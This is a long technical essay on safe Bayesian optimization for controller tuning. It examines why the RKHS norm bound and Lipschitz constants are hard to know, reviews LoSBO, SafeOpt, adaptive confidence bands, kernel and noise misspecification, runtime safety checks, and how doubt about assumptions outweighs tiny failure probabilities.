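Fiedler and colleagues looked through the known formulas for the RKHS norm for one that turns an engineer's knowledge into a number. Some work for any kernel and take a maximum or minimum over finite sets of points, but they need exact values of the unknown function, and computing them generally gives only lower bounds. Others express the norm as a weighted sum of squared coefficients, or as an energy in which high frequencies count most. These explain what the norm penalises, but the researchers know of no realistic case in which anyone has used them to derive a valid B from prior knowledge.

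Most of machine learning has never needed a value for B, the bound on the target function's RKHS norm. To prove how quickly a support vector machine learns, for instance, it is enough to know that the target function lies in a suitable RKHS, and the algorithm never uses the norm. A safe controller, however, needs B to compute its error band before the first move, and it can't rely on crashes during tuning to reveal that B is too small.

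The claim has an exception, though not a very useful one. In one dimension with the roughest Matérn kernel, the formula above gives B directly. If the designer knows that g never exceeds 1 in size and that L = 1, then ‖g‖² is at most 3, so B = 1.73 is valid. But if noiseless measurements at −0.5 and 0.5 both give zero, the kernel bound allows g(0) to be as large as 1.18, which is worse than the designer's original limit of 1. The Lipschitz constant alone gives a limit of 0.5. To benefit from a smoother kernel, the designer needs limits on higher derivatives, and the required order rises with the number of state variables. With six state variables, the norm of every Matérn kernel involves smoothness beyond the third derivative, and few engineers could bound the fourth derivative of a drone's drag.

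Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't solve the problem either. In a test by Fiedler and colleagues on functions with a true norm of 10, 30% of SafeOpt runs failed to get started when the algorithm had the correct norm. With B = 20, this rose to 68%. And without a rough idea of the norm's size, a designer can't tell whether 20 is a cautious choice or a dangerously low one.

### Safety from L alone

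Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety shouldn't depend on B. They propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), a version of SafeOpt for tuning controllers by trial. The original SafeOpt uses both B and L. LoSBO removes the assumption about B but needs a hard limit E on the measurement noise, whereas SafeOpt can work with sub-Gaussian noise.

Let f be the true score and h the safety threshold. After a trial at setting x₁ with measured score y, LoSBO adds to its safe set every setting x for which

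y − E − L·|x − x₁| ≥ h

The noise is at most E, so f(x₁) is at least y − E. Moving from x₁ to x lowers the score by at most L·|x − x₁|, so f(x) is at least y − E − L·|x − x₁|, which is at least h. Since the first trial uses a setting already known to be safe, every later trial is safe too.

In the earlier SafeOpt example, a lower bound of 0.5 on the score at a gain of 1.2 certified gains up to 1.45. With a noise limit of 0.05, LoSBO gets the same bound from a single measured score of 0.55. The proof involves no δ because the guarantee holds with certainty.

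LoSBO still uses a GP, but only to decide which of the safe settings to try next. If the GP's kernel or its β is wrong, the search may be slow, but it remains safe. The user can therefore tune β freely, even during the search. The user can't do this in SafeOpt, because there β determines which settings count as safe.

The researchers tested each algorithm on 100 functions generated with a squared exponential kernel, running it 10,000 times per function with 20 trials per run. LoSBO used β = 2, which is too small for a valid error band on these functions. On average, it reached 91% of the best possible score, measured from the safety threshold, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to get started. It never tried an unsafe setting, as expected, because the researchers computed L from the true function and added 10%. The experiment shows that LoSBO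 searches well when it has a good L, but it doesn't show how to get one.

SafeOpt also has a proof that, under certain conditions on the kernel, it finds the best setting it can safely reach. LoSBO has no such proof, because the original argument requires the safety check to use the GP, and LoSBO's check does not. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO sometimes fails to explore properly, though they did not see this in their experiments.

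The algorithm can get stuck where the true score is positive but smaller than the noise limit. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the real noise limit, because otherwise noise can make a safe setting look unsafe and trigger a needless emergency stop. Suppose the real limit is 0.05, so E is 0.1, and the true score is 0.04 on a long plateau. No measurement there can exceed 0.09, so y − E is always negative and the safe set never grows from the plateau. An algorithm that averages repeated measurements could establish that the score is above zero and keep expanding the safe set.

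### L can be hard to know too

An obvious objection to LoSBO is that it replaces one unknown constant with another. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe partly accept this and write that practitioners have to judge the assumptions case by case. They are right that L is easier to reason about, because it means the same thing whatever the kernel and an engineer can say what would have to be true of the machine for L to be wrong.

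But LoSBO needs a Lipschitz constant for the score as a function of the controller's settings, which is often harder to find than one for the dynamics. For the cart without g or noise, a push of −κx, where κ is the gain, multiplies the position by 1 − κ at each step. The cart starts at 0.5 and runs for 50 steps in a simulation that lets it go past the end of the rail. The score is 1 minus the cart's largest distance from the centre.

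For every gain between 0 and 2, the cart never moves further from the centre than where it started, and the score is 0.5. Above 2, it overshoots by more at every step. At a gain of 2.2, it ends up 4,550 units from the centre, and the slope of the score there is about −190,000. If the search range includes 2.2, a smoothness constant L valid for the whole range is so large that a score of 0.5 certifies only gains within three millionths of the one tested.

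A limit of 50 would be enough, because the score never gets steeper than that before it reaches zero at a gain of about 2.014. But to know this, the designer has to know how quickly the cart becomes unstable, and the cautious search was supposed to avoid learning that by making the cart unstable. Knowing the physics of the rail and the motor doesn't directly give the designer the limit, but simulating the whole control loop might.

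### A bump between the measurements

Neither constant is easy to get from prior knowledge, and estimates from data can be too low. Suppose the cart measures g every 0.1 units without noise and gets zero each time. The largest slope between any two measurements is zero, so the natural estimate of L is zero. But g could have a tent-shaped bump that peaks at 0.3 halfway between two neighbouring measurements, with a slope of 0.3/0.05 = 6. A taller bump would be steeper and still give the same data.

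The norm behaves in the same way. Of all functions that pass through a set of noise-free measurements, one has the smallest norm, and a computer can calculate it. The true norm is at least that large. For a function that is zero at all measured points and has height a at some other point x, the smallest possible norm is

a / σ(x)

where σ is the GP's standard deviation for noise-free data. For the cart with measurements at −0.5 and 0.5 and ℓ = 1, σ(0) is 0.174, so a bump of height 0.3 at the centre requires a norm of at least 1.72. If both measurements are zero, the data are compatible with a norm of 0, a norm of 1.72 and any larger norm.

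Finite data can therefore refute a value of B or L but never confirm one. For example, if the smoothest function that fits the data to within the noise limit has a norm of 3, then B = 1 is wrong. Engineers should still run this check because it takes almost no effort.

Taking more measurements leaves smaller gaps where a bump could go undetected, but noise can also mask a bump at a measured place. If the cart measures g four times at each of 100 places, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02, the average at each place has a standard deviation of 0.01. Even if g is zero everywhere, the largest of the 100 averages will typically be about 0.025, so a real bump of 0.02 at one unknown place would usually not stand out.

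### Why an honest band can't adapt

One might hope for a cleverer method that estimates the roughness of g and draws a narrow band if g looks smooth and a wide one if it looks rough. Statisticians have studied this idea closely. They call a band honest if it contains the function with the promised probability for every function in a class, from some known number of measurements onwards. A band is adaptive if its width also shrinks as fast as the smoothness of the particular function allows. For functions with s bounded derivatives, the best possible width with n measurements shrinks like

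(ln n / n)^( s/(2s+1) )

With a million measurements and ignoring constants, this gives 0.024 for s = 1 and 0.011 for s = 2.

In *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, Hoffmann and Nickl (2011) restate a theorem by Low for a related problem, estimating a probability density from a sample. If a band is honest for the rougher class, it is wider than the smoother class requires for some functions in the smoother class, by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate. Estimating the function itself doesn't have this problem, because known methods don't need to be told that a function is smooth to estimate it as accurately as possible. So an engineer can have an excellent model but no honest band narrow enough to show how good it is.

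The proof is a version of the bump argument. Suppose an honest band were narrow whenever the function is flat. We could then use the band to test for bumps. It would contain no function with a bump when the true function is flat, and because it is honest, it would have to contain the true function when that function has a bump. But the bumps in the proof are so small and could be in so many places that no test can distinguish a flat function from one with a bump, so such a band can't exist.

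Genovese and Wasserman, in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, prove a similar result for regression with Gaussian noise, which is closer to what a controller does. For functions on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant L, the average width of an honest band is at least of the order

(L·σ²)^(1/3) · (ln n / n)^(1/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds for every function in the class, even a perfectly flat one. A band whose width the statistician fixes in advance does almost as well, so the data mainly determine where the band is centred. If the designer makes L eight times larger to be safe, the minimum width doubles even though the rail hasn't changed. If the designer assumes nothing about the function, the band doesn't shrink at all as measurements accumulate at new places.

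Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the band's width depends on "the greatest roughness we are willing to assume". They call the widths essentially arbitrary because people usually choose this roughness loosely and can't check it. They suggest that sometimes the band should only have to contain a simplified version of the function, without its isolated spikes. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to see the main features of a curve, but a spike can cause a controller to crash.

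These theorems are about Lipschitz functions and related classes rather than balls in an RKHS, and they assume data collected at random or on a fixed grid. They don't directly cover a controller that chooses its own measurements. But such a controller still faces the same basic difficulty, because it has no information about where a small bump might be.

Hoffmann and Nickl also show that adaptive bands can give a weaker guarantee. Such a band contains each fixed function with the stated probability once there are enough data, but how much is enough depends on the unknown function. They call these bands "dishonest". This guarantee is of little use for a controller that has to be safe with the data it already has. Many claims that a method is "asymptotically" valid offer only this weaker guarantee.

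### Assuming that roughness shows at every scale

An honest adaptive band becomes possible if one excludes functions that are rough but very close to a smooth one, as Hoffmann and Nickl do. The remaining functions are either smooth or rough enough for a test to detect, and they show how far apart the two groups must be. Hoffmann and Nickl still need a known limit on the size of the functions and their derivatives. They prove that an honest band can't shrink at the best rate for every value of this limit unless the limit can be determined from the data, which is impossible without further assumptions.

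Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, relies on a condition that needs no such limit. He uses wavelets to split a function into details of different sizes, from coarse to fine. The function is self-similar if its roughness, measured over any range of scales from level j to level ρj, is at least a fraction ε of its overall roughness M. Its behavior at fine scales, which noise hides, can then be predicted from coarser scales that are visible in the data. For self-similar functions, Bull constructs bands that are honest whatever M is, and whose width adapts to the true smoothness.

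The self-similarity condition is close to the weakest that works. If the scales at which the function shows its roughness may lie even slightly further apart, adaptive bands become impossible again. The condition also excludes very few functions, in the sense that a function whose details are drawn at random from a certain natural distribution is self-similar for some ε and ρ with probability one.

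Whether this reassures a control engineer depends on how the machine can fail. A rough casting may well look similar at different magnifications, but a precisely ground rail with a single narrow dent can violate the condition for the chosen ε and ρ, and the controller has to account for that dent. Real dents are not drawn from Bull's distribution. The designer also has to choose ε and ρ. Bull suggests basing them on knowledge of the field or on convention, as with 95% confidence levels, but leaves open whether this is suitable in practice. His assumption is probably easier to accept than an arbitrary B, but it still concerns details that nobody has observed.

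### Tuning the kernel by likelihood

Most people let software choose the kernel's parameters. The usual method is maximum marginal likelihood, which picks the length scale that makes the measured data most likely under the GP. This often gives good predictions, and many users then trust σ(x) as well.

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, studied this practice for a prior that closely resembles the squared exponential GP. Their theorem concerns an idealised form of regression with continuous noisy data. It covers well-behaved functions of limited smoothness, which satisfy a self-similarity condition like Bull's. For all of them, the probability that the tuned 95% credible set contains the true function tends to zero as data accumulate, even if one widens the set by a factor that grows more slowly than √(ln n).

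So the failure isn't limited to functions with hidden bumps. Likelihood tuning makes the length scale too long for these functions, so the model is too smooth and too confident. A slightly widened credible set does work for extremely smooth functions, the kind that the squared exponential kernel fits well.

Hadji and Szábo found similar results in a simulation with ordinary regression data. They fitted a function with one sharp peak 100 times for each sample size and counted how often the 95% interval at a given point contained the true value. At one point near the peak, coverage fell from 84% with 100 measurements to 69% with 500 and 57% with 1,000. At the peak itself, coverage for the same sample sizes was 1%, 1% and 0%. At a third point, far from the peak, it was between 92% and 98%. This is a problem for a controller because an engineer who checks the model at a few points far from such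 a peak will find that it works.

Multiplying the interval's width by ln n raised coverage to at least 96% everywhere, but it made the intervals almost seven times as wide with 1,000 measurements. Hadji and Szábo prefer to shorten the length scale by a logarithmic factor. This more than doubled the width with 1,000 measurements and raised coverage near the peak to 97%, but coverage at the peak itself was still only 50%.

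A more careful Bayesian would assign the length scale a probability distribution instead of a single value. For this method too, Hadji and Szábo prove good coverage only after widening the credible sets by a logarithmic factor, and only for functions whose fine details are limited by their coarser ones. The calculation then includes uncertainty about the length scale, but the result depends on the designer's choice of distribution and on the assumption about fine details.

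### What each estimator has to assume

No estimator can avoid the bump argument, so each has to add an assumption that rules the bump out. For L, the simplest estimate is the steepest slope between two measurements, with a correction for noise. If each noise value is at most R in size, then for any two measurements

L ≥ ( |y₁ − y₂| − 2R ) / |x₁ − x₂|

This is a valid lower bound. To turn it into an upper bound, the designer could assume that the second derivative of g never exceeds some C. In one dimension without noise, the slope at any point between two neighbouring measurements then differs from their average slope by at most C times the spacing. With C = 2 and a spacing of 0.1, the designer adds 0.2 to the steepest observed slope and has a valid L. But the designer then has to know C, which is no easier than knowing L. Multiplying the steepest slope by a safety factor also relies on an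 assumption of this kind, but an unstated one.

Fiedler and colleagues raise a more practical objection. The measurements used to estimate L must be safe, but the controller needs L to decide which measurements are safe. An estimate from the initial safe region may be too low if the function is steeper outside it.

A natural starting point for estimating the norm is the smallest-norm function that fits the data. Its norm rises toward the true norm as one adds measurements. According to Wenzel and colleagues, earlier researchers used this increase to estimate the true norm, and a 2025 paper on approximating model predictive controllers assumed that the increase follows an exponential curve. The theory does not guarantee an exponential increase.

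Wenzel and colleagues replace the assumed curve with one derived from theory. Let s be the smallest-norm function through measurements on a grid with spacing h. The true function f then satisfies

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

A computer can calculate the first term on the right. The second is the part of the norm that the grid does not capture. For Matérn and similar kernels, if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, this part shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. The method computes ‖s‖² on finer and finer grids, fits a curve of the form c − c′·hᵇ, and takes c, the curve's value at h = 0. A second method measures how much s changes from one grid to the next and adds up the changes still to come to estimate an upper bound on the norm.

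The estimates were very accurate on the test functions. For sin(2πx) under the middle kernel, the true norm is 21.192, and the first method gave 21.190 and the second 21.288. According to the paper, the second method always gave an upper bound where the true norm was known. But in the paper's table, its estimate for the same sine wave under the roughest kernel is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible here, but it shows that the second method doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

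The researchers acknowledge that using their theory with finitely many points is "to some extent heuristic" and compare it to using the central limit theorem for a finite sample. The theory describes how the missing norm behaves once the grid is fine enough, but doesn't specify how fine that is. A bump narrower than the finest spacing leaves the fitted curve unchanged.

The method also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, and every measurement must be safe to take. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and the method is so far practical only for functions of few variables. If a cart could measure g without noise at 513 evenly spaced points, they would be about 0.004 apart. With L = 1, it would then know g to within 0.002 everywhere and would hardly need B.

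Estimating the norm makes more sense when the unknown function is a slow computer program rather than a machine, because running the program at thousands of states is safe and free of noise. In the paper's control example, the program is a model predictive controller for a chemical reactor with two state variables. It has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, so the designer wants to replace it with a fast approximation. The estimated norm was 46. For an approximation built from 50 samples, an error bound based on that estimate held at all 10,000 points of a test grid.

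A designer could apply the same method to a detailed simulator and use the result as B for the real machine. This assumes that the real g is no rougher than the simulated one under the chosen kernel. A few safe measurements on the machine could refute that assumption but not prove it.

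## What happens when an assumption is wrong, and what is δ then worth?

If B is too small, the software does not detect it. The regression still returns μ and σ, and the controller still acts as if the band μ ± βσ contained g. In their 2024 study of SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues measured how often such a band fails to contain the function and how often the algorithm then tries something unsafe. They also tested a more common shortcut of ignoring the formula for β and setting it to 2.

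### A scaling factor of 2

The band μ ± 2σ can miss part of the true function much more than 5% of the time, even though a Gaussian variable stays within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. In one experiment, researchers generated 100 random functions on [−2, 2], each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. They gave the regression the correct kernel and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function failed the check.

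The reported standard deviation of this count is 3,882. It would be only about 45 if every function had the same 27% chance of failing, and the largest possible value for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average is about 4,450. So most of the functions must have failed either almost always or almost never, and the noise can't have had much effect on whether they failed.

This probably happens because all the measurements came from [0, 1], while the check covered [−2, 2]. Far from the data, μ is close to 0 and σ is close to 1, so the band runs from about −2 to 2. But a function of norm 10 can be as large as 10, and if it exceeds 2 somewhere far from the data, it breaks the bound in practically every data set, regardless of the noise. The valid formula prevents this by setting β to the norm bound plus a term for the noise. With B = 10, the band far from the data is at least as wide as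 ±10, so no function of norm 10 can leave it there.

SafeOpt moves outwards from settings it has already certified, which gives some force to the objection that no sensible engineer would trust a model so far from its data. But SafeOpt still relies on predictions for settings it hasn't tried, so the researchers also ran the algorithm itself.

### From a broken bound to an unsafe trial

In the paper's experiments, the safety threshold for each function was slightly below the function's average value. SafeOpt started from a setting known to be safe and had a valid Lipschitz constant. On the function the paper discusses in detail, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2. It never did when β came from the valid formula with the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01. When the norm in that formula was set to 2.5 instead, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 1,338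 runs.

The paper's summary of all 100 functions shows that this function was the worst of them:

| How β was set | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Formula with B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |

Unsafe runs are much rarer than runs in which the function leaves the confidence band. SafeOpt's safety check uses only the band's lower edge at settings it has already certified, so the function can rise above the band anywhere, or fall below it at other settings, without making the run unsafe.

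In the second row, the norm bound is too small by a factor of four, yet the average failure rate of 0.859% is below the promised 1%. The frequentist guarantee requires the failure rate to be at most 1% for every function with a norm below B, so a low average isn't enough. An engineer who tested this version on a collection of random functions might wrongly conclude that the guarantee holds, when the one function that describes their machine could have a failure rate above 1%.

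With the true norm, there were no unsafe runs in a million, where the theorem would have allowed 10,000, but the search was slower. With either of the two invalid settings, nearly every run got started, and SafeOpt reached 89% of the best possible score on average, compared with 82% for the true norm, which helps explain why people choose 2.

### Fixed scaling factors today

Stenger and colleagues write in their review of the past decade of work on controller tuning that most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. Their examples date from 2016 to 2023, so this may be less true of the newest work. They add that such constants often invalidate the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

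Whether that is enough depends on how serious a failure is. If a robot can fall over without damage, a few falls are acceptable, and a designer can adjust β until they become rare. Fiedler and colleagues object that SafeOpt was meant to solve a different problem, in which no failure is acceptable.

Some newer work does compute β from the data. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), for example, use the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*. In their main test, four simulated vehicles follow a leader at 30 metres per second, and each tunes its own controller while communicating only with its neighbours. The vehicles never crashed in 50 episodes. But the formula still needs a norm bound, and they assume B = 5. In their numerical examples they assume B = 1 and generate functions with a norm of 1, but under a different kernel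 from the one in the model, so the assumption may not hold there either. Computing β is better than fixing it at 2, but the safety of the result still depends on a guess at B.

### A kernel with the wrong length scale

Even a correct norm applies to only one kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with Matérn kernels and a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the average can't exceed the worst case. With either figure, though, the failure rate for the worst function was more than nine times the permitted 1%.

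A longer length scale makes σ smaller between measurements, because it assumes a function that changes more slowly. It can also increase the true function's norm, because the function is rougher relative to the kernel. For the Matérn kernel in the middle column of the earlier table of norms, a length scale four times as long can multiply the norm by up to 8, so a function with a norm of 10 might then need B = 80.

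With the squared exponential kernel, choosing too long a length scale can make the function's norm infinite. For example, a function that is a single copy of the kernel has norm 1 when the designer uses its correct length scale. If the designer's length scale is 30% too long, the norm is 1.18. At 40% it is 1.89, and from about 41.4% it is infinite, so no B is large enough. The band may still contain the function, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect it.

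Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations caused by incorrect GP parameters when tuning a racecar. As a precaution, many researchers now keep these parameters fixed during safe tuning, usually with a fairly rough Matérn kernel and a short length scale. This stops the software from settling on an overconfident length scale partway through. But somebody still has to choose the fixed value, and Stenger and colleagues concede that it isn't always clear how to do this for a truly unknown function.

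Making the length scale too short is usually safer than making it too long, but when Fiedler and colleagues made it five times too short, the algorithm performed worse than when it was four times too long. A designer who shortens the length scale also has to reconsider B, because the change raises the norm of a nearly flat function.

### Noise with heavier tails

In the betting argument behind β, sub-Gaussian noise keeps the gambler's wealth from rising on average. If the noise has heavier tails, extreme values can multiply her wealth so much that her average wealth becomes infinite, and the bound on the noise error no longer follows.

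Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom is a mild example. Its density looks much like a Gaussian, but a value of magnitude 5 or more is about 70 times as likely as under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A designer who looked at a few hundred noise values might not notice the difference.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) proposes simulating the noise instead of assuming that it is sub-Gaussian. Before each update, the method draws m values from the noise distribution and uses the largest as a limit on the real noise. The probability that the real noise exceeds this limit more than 10% of the time is at most 0.9ᵐ. The method allows a total probability of 0.001 for this over the whole run and gives each later trial a smaller share, so the first trial needs 71 draws and the fiftieth needs 145.

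These limits replace the noise term in β, but the method then doesn't benefit from averaging. For noise of constant strength, the new term can grow roughly with the square root of the number of trials, whereas the log determinant in the usual formula often grows much more slowly.

In their demonstration, the noise follows the t distribution above, and its scale is proportional to the setting being tried. SafeOpt with the usual bound tried an unsafe setting, and the new method didn't. But the usual bound used a noise scale of R = 0.00001, and at a setting of 0.1 the noise already has a standard deviation of 0.022, more than 2,000 times as large. The example therefore shows the effect of a badly wrong noise scale more than the effect of heavy tails.

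The method applies the 10% failure probability to each trial separately, although the safety theorem states it for the whole run. If every limit failed 10% of the time, independently, at least one would fail in 99.5% of runs with 50 trials. One failure may not matter, because β depends on the combined size of all the noise values, and the limits are usually generous. A designer who wants 10% for the whole run can allow 0.2% per trial, which takes between about 3,700 and 7,600 draws each time and still needs little computing time.

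The method requires a noise distribution to draw from. If the designer draws from a Gaussian and the real noise has heavier tails, the limits will be too low. The method still assumes that the designer knows the RKHS norm.

### Noise with a memory

The theorems let the controller choose its inputs based on past noise, but they require each new noise value to average zero given everything that has happened so far. A gust of wind that lasts several seconds violates this assumption, and so does a sensor that warms up and reads slightly high all afternoon.

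Suppose the cart's sensor adds 0.01 to every measurement of g during one session. This error stays within the noise limit of 0.01, so someone who checks only the size of the noise will find nothing wrong. After 1,000 measurements at the same place, with B = 1, δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the band there has shrunk to a half-width of 0.0046, but its centre is about 0.01 away from g, so it misses the true value. More data of the same kind would only make the band narrower.

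The deterministic bounds, which allow for biased noise, would have been wider here, but they would have contained g.

### An inexact position

Many of the theorems also assume that the controller knows the exact state. A real cart has a position sensor with its own error. Write the measured position as x̂ = x + e. The controller computes its measurement of g from two successive positions, so it obtains

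g(x) + w + e⁺ − e

and files the result under x̂, although it belongs to x. The error e appears in this measurement with a minus sign, and it appeared in the previous one with a plus sign, so neighbouring measurements are correlated.

Recording measurements at the wrong position also blurs the function. Suppose the rail has a dent that produces an extra push of 0.03 at its centre, falling to zero over a distance of 0.03 on either side. If the position error is equally likely to take any value between −0.03 and 0.03, the extra push measured at the dent's recorded centre averages only 0.015. Taking more measurements doesn't help, because their average converges to 0.015 instead of 0.03.

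If the sensor error never exceeds 0.005 and L = 1, the total error in each measurement is at most 0.01 + 2·0.005 + 0.005 = 0.025. The designer can use this as the noise limit in one of the deterministic bounds. The controller also needs extra room when it steers, because the cart may start from a slightly different place than the sensor indicates.

### A machine that wears

All the theorems so far assume that g stays the same, but it changes as bearings wear and batteries age. Old measurements then constrain an outdated version of g. The problem is worse for methods whose set of candidate functions can only shrink.

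If the designer can bound how fast g changes, old data remain useful for a while. The cart's measurement at 0.5 put g(0.5) between 0.06 and 0.08. If wear can change g by at most 0.001 per hour at any position, time can be treated as another input to g, with that rate as its Lipschitz constant. After 100 hours, g(0.5) could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.18. With L = 1, a fresh measurement gives the same range for a position 0.1 away.

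Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to handle this in a GP. The first adds time to the kernel, so old measurements gradually lose influence. Researchers have applied it to safe tuning in a simulation of a rotating drive whose damping changed steadily. The second keeps an ordinary kernel and deletes old data, either on a fixed schedule or when the machine's behaviour appears to have changed. A 2024 experiment used this approach to tune the position controller of a quadcopter with changing dynamics.

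Adding time to the kernel introduces another assumption that can be wrong. In the work on groups of vehicles, each vehicle's results change because distant vehicles are adjusting their controllers. Tokmak and colleagues represent this as change over time and design a kernel that allows the most abrupt changes halfway through the tuning. They based this shape on a small three-agent example. The kernel would be a poor fit for a fleet in which one vehicle suddenly changed its settings near the end.

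Deleting data widens the band again, so a position that the controller had certified may lose its certificate while the cart is there. The controller then needs a backup that works from that position, but its backup may have been designed only for the starting region.

### Between two measurements

Most of the theorems treat time as a series of steps and don't cover what happens between them. A drone that flies at up to 5 metres per second and measures its position ten times a second could go 25 centimetres past a limit and return before the next measurement.

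Limiting the acceleration as well gives a much better answer. If the drone satisfies the limit at two measurements separated by a time T, and its acceleration never exceeds a, it can overshoot in between by at most

a·T²/8

For an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared and an interval of a tenth of a second, this is 1.25 centimetres. The designer can allow for it by moving the limit inwards by that amount.

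The time steps also have to be equally long. The cart's g is the extra distance it moves in one step, so if a busy computer sends a command late, g changes for that step.

### Checks while the machine runs

The cart can detect some of these errors before they cause damage by comparing its position after every move with the position the model predicted. If the difference is larger than βσ + 0.01, either g was outside the band or the noise exceeded its limit. With bounded noise, this check never raises a false alarm as long as the assumptions hold.

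In the earlier example of a lasting error, the model put g(0.8) between −0.05 and 0.05 while the true value was 0.3, and the cart ran off the end of the rail. Suppose the model's bounds at 0.6 are equally narrow. With L = 1, g(0.6) must be at least 0.1. If it is 0.1 and the controller aims for 0.7 from there, the cart lands near 0.8, about 0.1 from the prediction. The check allows only 0.06, so it fails while the cart is still on the rail and the backup controller can bring it back. A direct jump from the centre to 0.8 would have given no such warning.

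Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2018), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, build a check of this kind into the controller. They compute a safe set from a GP's estimate of the disturbances and normally let a learning algorithm act freely inside it. A safety controller takes over at the edge of the set or whenever new observations reduce confidence in the model. In their experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. The quadrotor also retreated to safety when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance in mid-flight.

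Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues applied a similar idea to people in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). Their robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk and tracks how well its model fits the person's recent movements. When the fit is poor, the predictions spread out and the robot keeps farther away.

These checks work best against errors that build up gradually or first appear where the machine has room to react. They can't reveal a dent in a part of the rail that the cart hasn't visited. Each check also relies on something that must still work after the alarm, such as the backup controller, and a failed motor may disable the backup too.

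### Doubt about the assumptions

Let A stand for the statement that all the assumptions of a safety theorem are true: the norm bound, the kernel, the noise, the exact state, the constant dynamics and the backup controller. The theorem limits the probability of failure if A holds. It says nothing about the case in which A is false, where failure could be certain for all we know. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ δ·P(A) + P(not A)

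*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) uses this kind of decomposition to criticise very small risk estimates, with the safety of particle colliders as its main case. If the argument behind an estimate is more likely to be flawed than the estimated event is to occur, most of the remaining risk lies in the possible flaw. The paper distinguishes errors in the underlying theory, the model and the calculation, and all three occur in control theory. For example, the missing factor of 1/√λ in a published bound was a calculation error, which would make the noise term ten times too small with λ = 0.01.

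Suppose a designer sets δ = 10⁻⁹ and has a 1% doubt about A. The limit on the probability of failure is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.01000000099

Changing δ to 10⁻¹² would increase β only slightly, as its formula showed, but it would also alter only the last digits of the total. Even if the doubt about the assumption were one in 10,000, the second term would be 100,000 times larger than the current δ.

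The limit of 1% is pessimistic, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to a failure. Experiments with SafeOpt give a rough idea of how often it does. When the norm bound was too small by a factor of four, 0.859% of runs were unsafe on average, and 13.38% for the worst function. If the designer's 1% doubt were about exactly this kind of error, it would add between about 0.009 and 0.13 percentage points to the risk. Even the lower figure is more than 80,000 times as large as 10⁻⁹.

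The two terms in the formula contain different kinds of probability. In a frequentist theorem, δ is a probability over the noise, whereas P(not A) can only be the designer's degree of belief. We can legitimately combine them before the data come in, because the theorem holds for every function that satisfies A, and so also for any mixture of such functions. But nobody can measure a degree of belief as they would a failure rate, and two competent engineers might choose 0.1% and 10% for P(not A) on the same machine. This makes the total hard to estimate, but it doesn't justify reporting δ alone.

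### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation also uses the figure 10⁻⁹. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the agency's guidance interprets as an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

The guidance also explains where the number comes from. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them.

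A δ of 10⁻⁹ in a control theorem applies to the whole run, not to each hour. If a machine learns its model and then works for 10,000 hours, naively dividing δ by the running time gives a failure rate of 10⁻¹³ per hour, 10,000 times lower than the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. But that figure includes only failures caused by unlucky noise when the theorem's assumptions hold. If there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times higher than the target.

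The two numbers also rest on different evidence. Aviation engineers start from the failure rates of components, many of them known from years of service, and calculate how often dangerous combinations will occur. They make assumptions too, for example that two pumps fail independently. The controller's designer, however, chooses δ without using any record of failures, then calculates the matching β from the inequality.

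Aviation rules also don't rely on probability alone. They require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic failure. For mistakes in design and software, the guidance relies on disciplined development, review and testing, with more effort where the consequences are worse. A controller that depends on one learned model with one norm bound has a single point of failure, and a small δ doesn't remove it.

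A designer also could not prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour just by running the machine. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure.

### The case for conditional theorems

Although the second term usually dominates, proving the first is still useful, mainly because the proof lists everything that has to be true, and an engineer can work through that list. Data can show that a norm bound is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough. An engineer can also record the noise while the machine stands still, test it for correlation, compare old measurements with new ones, and calculate how far a drone can travel between samples.

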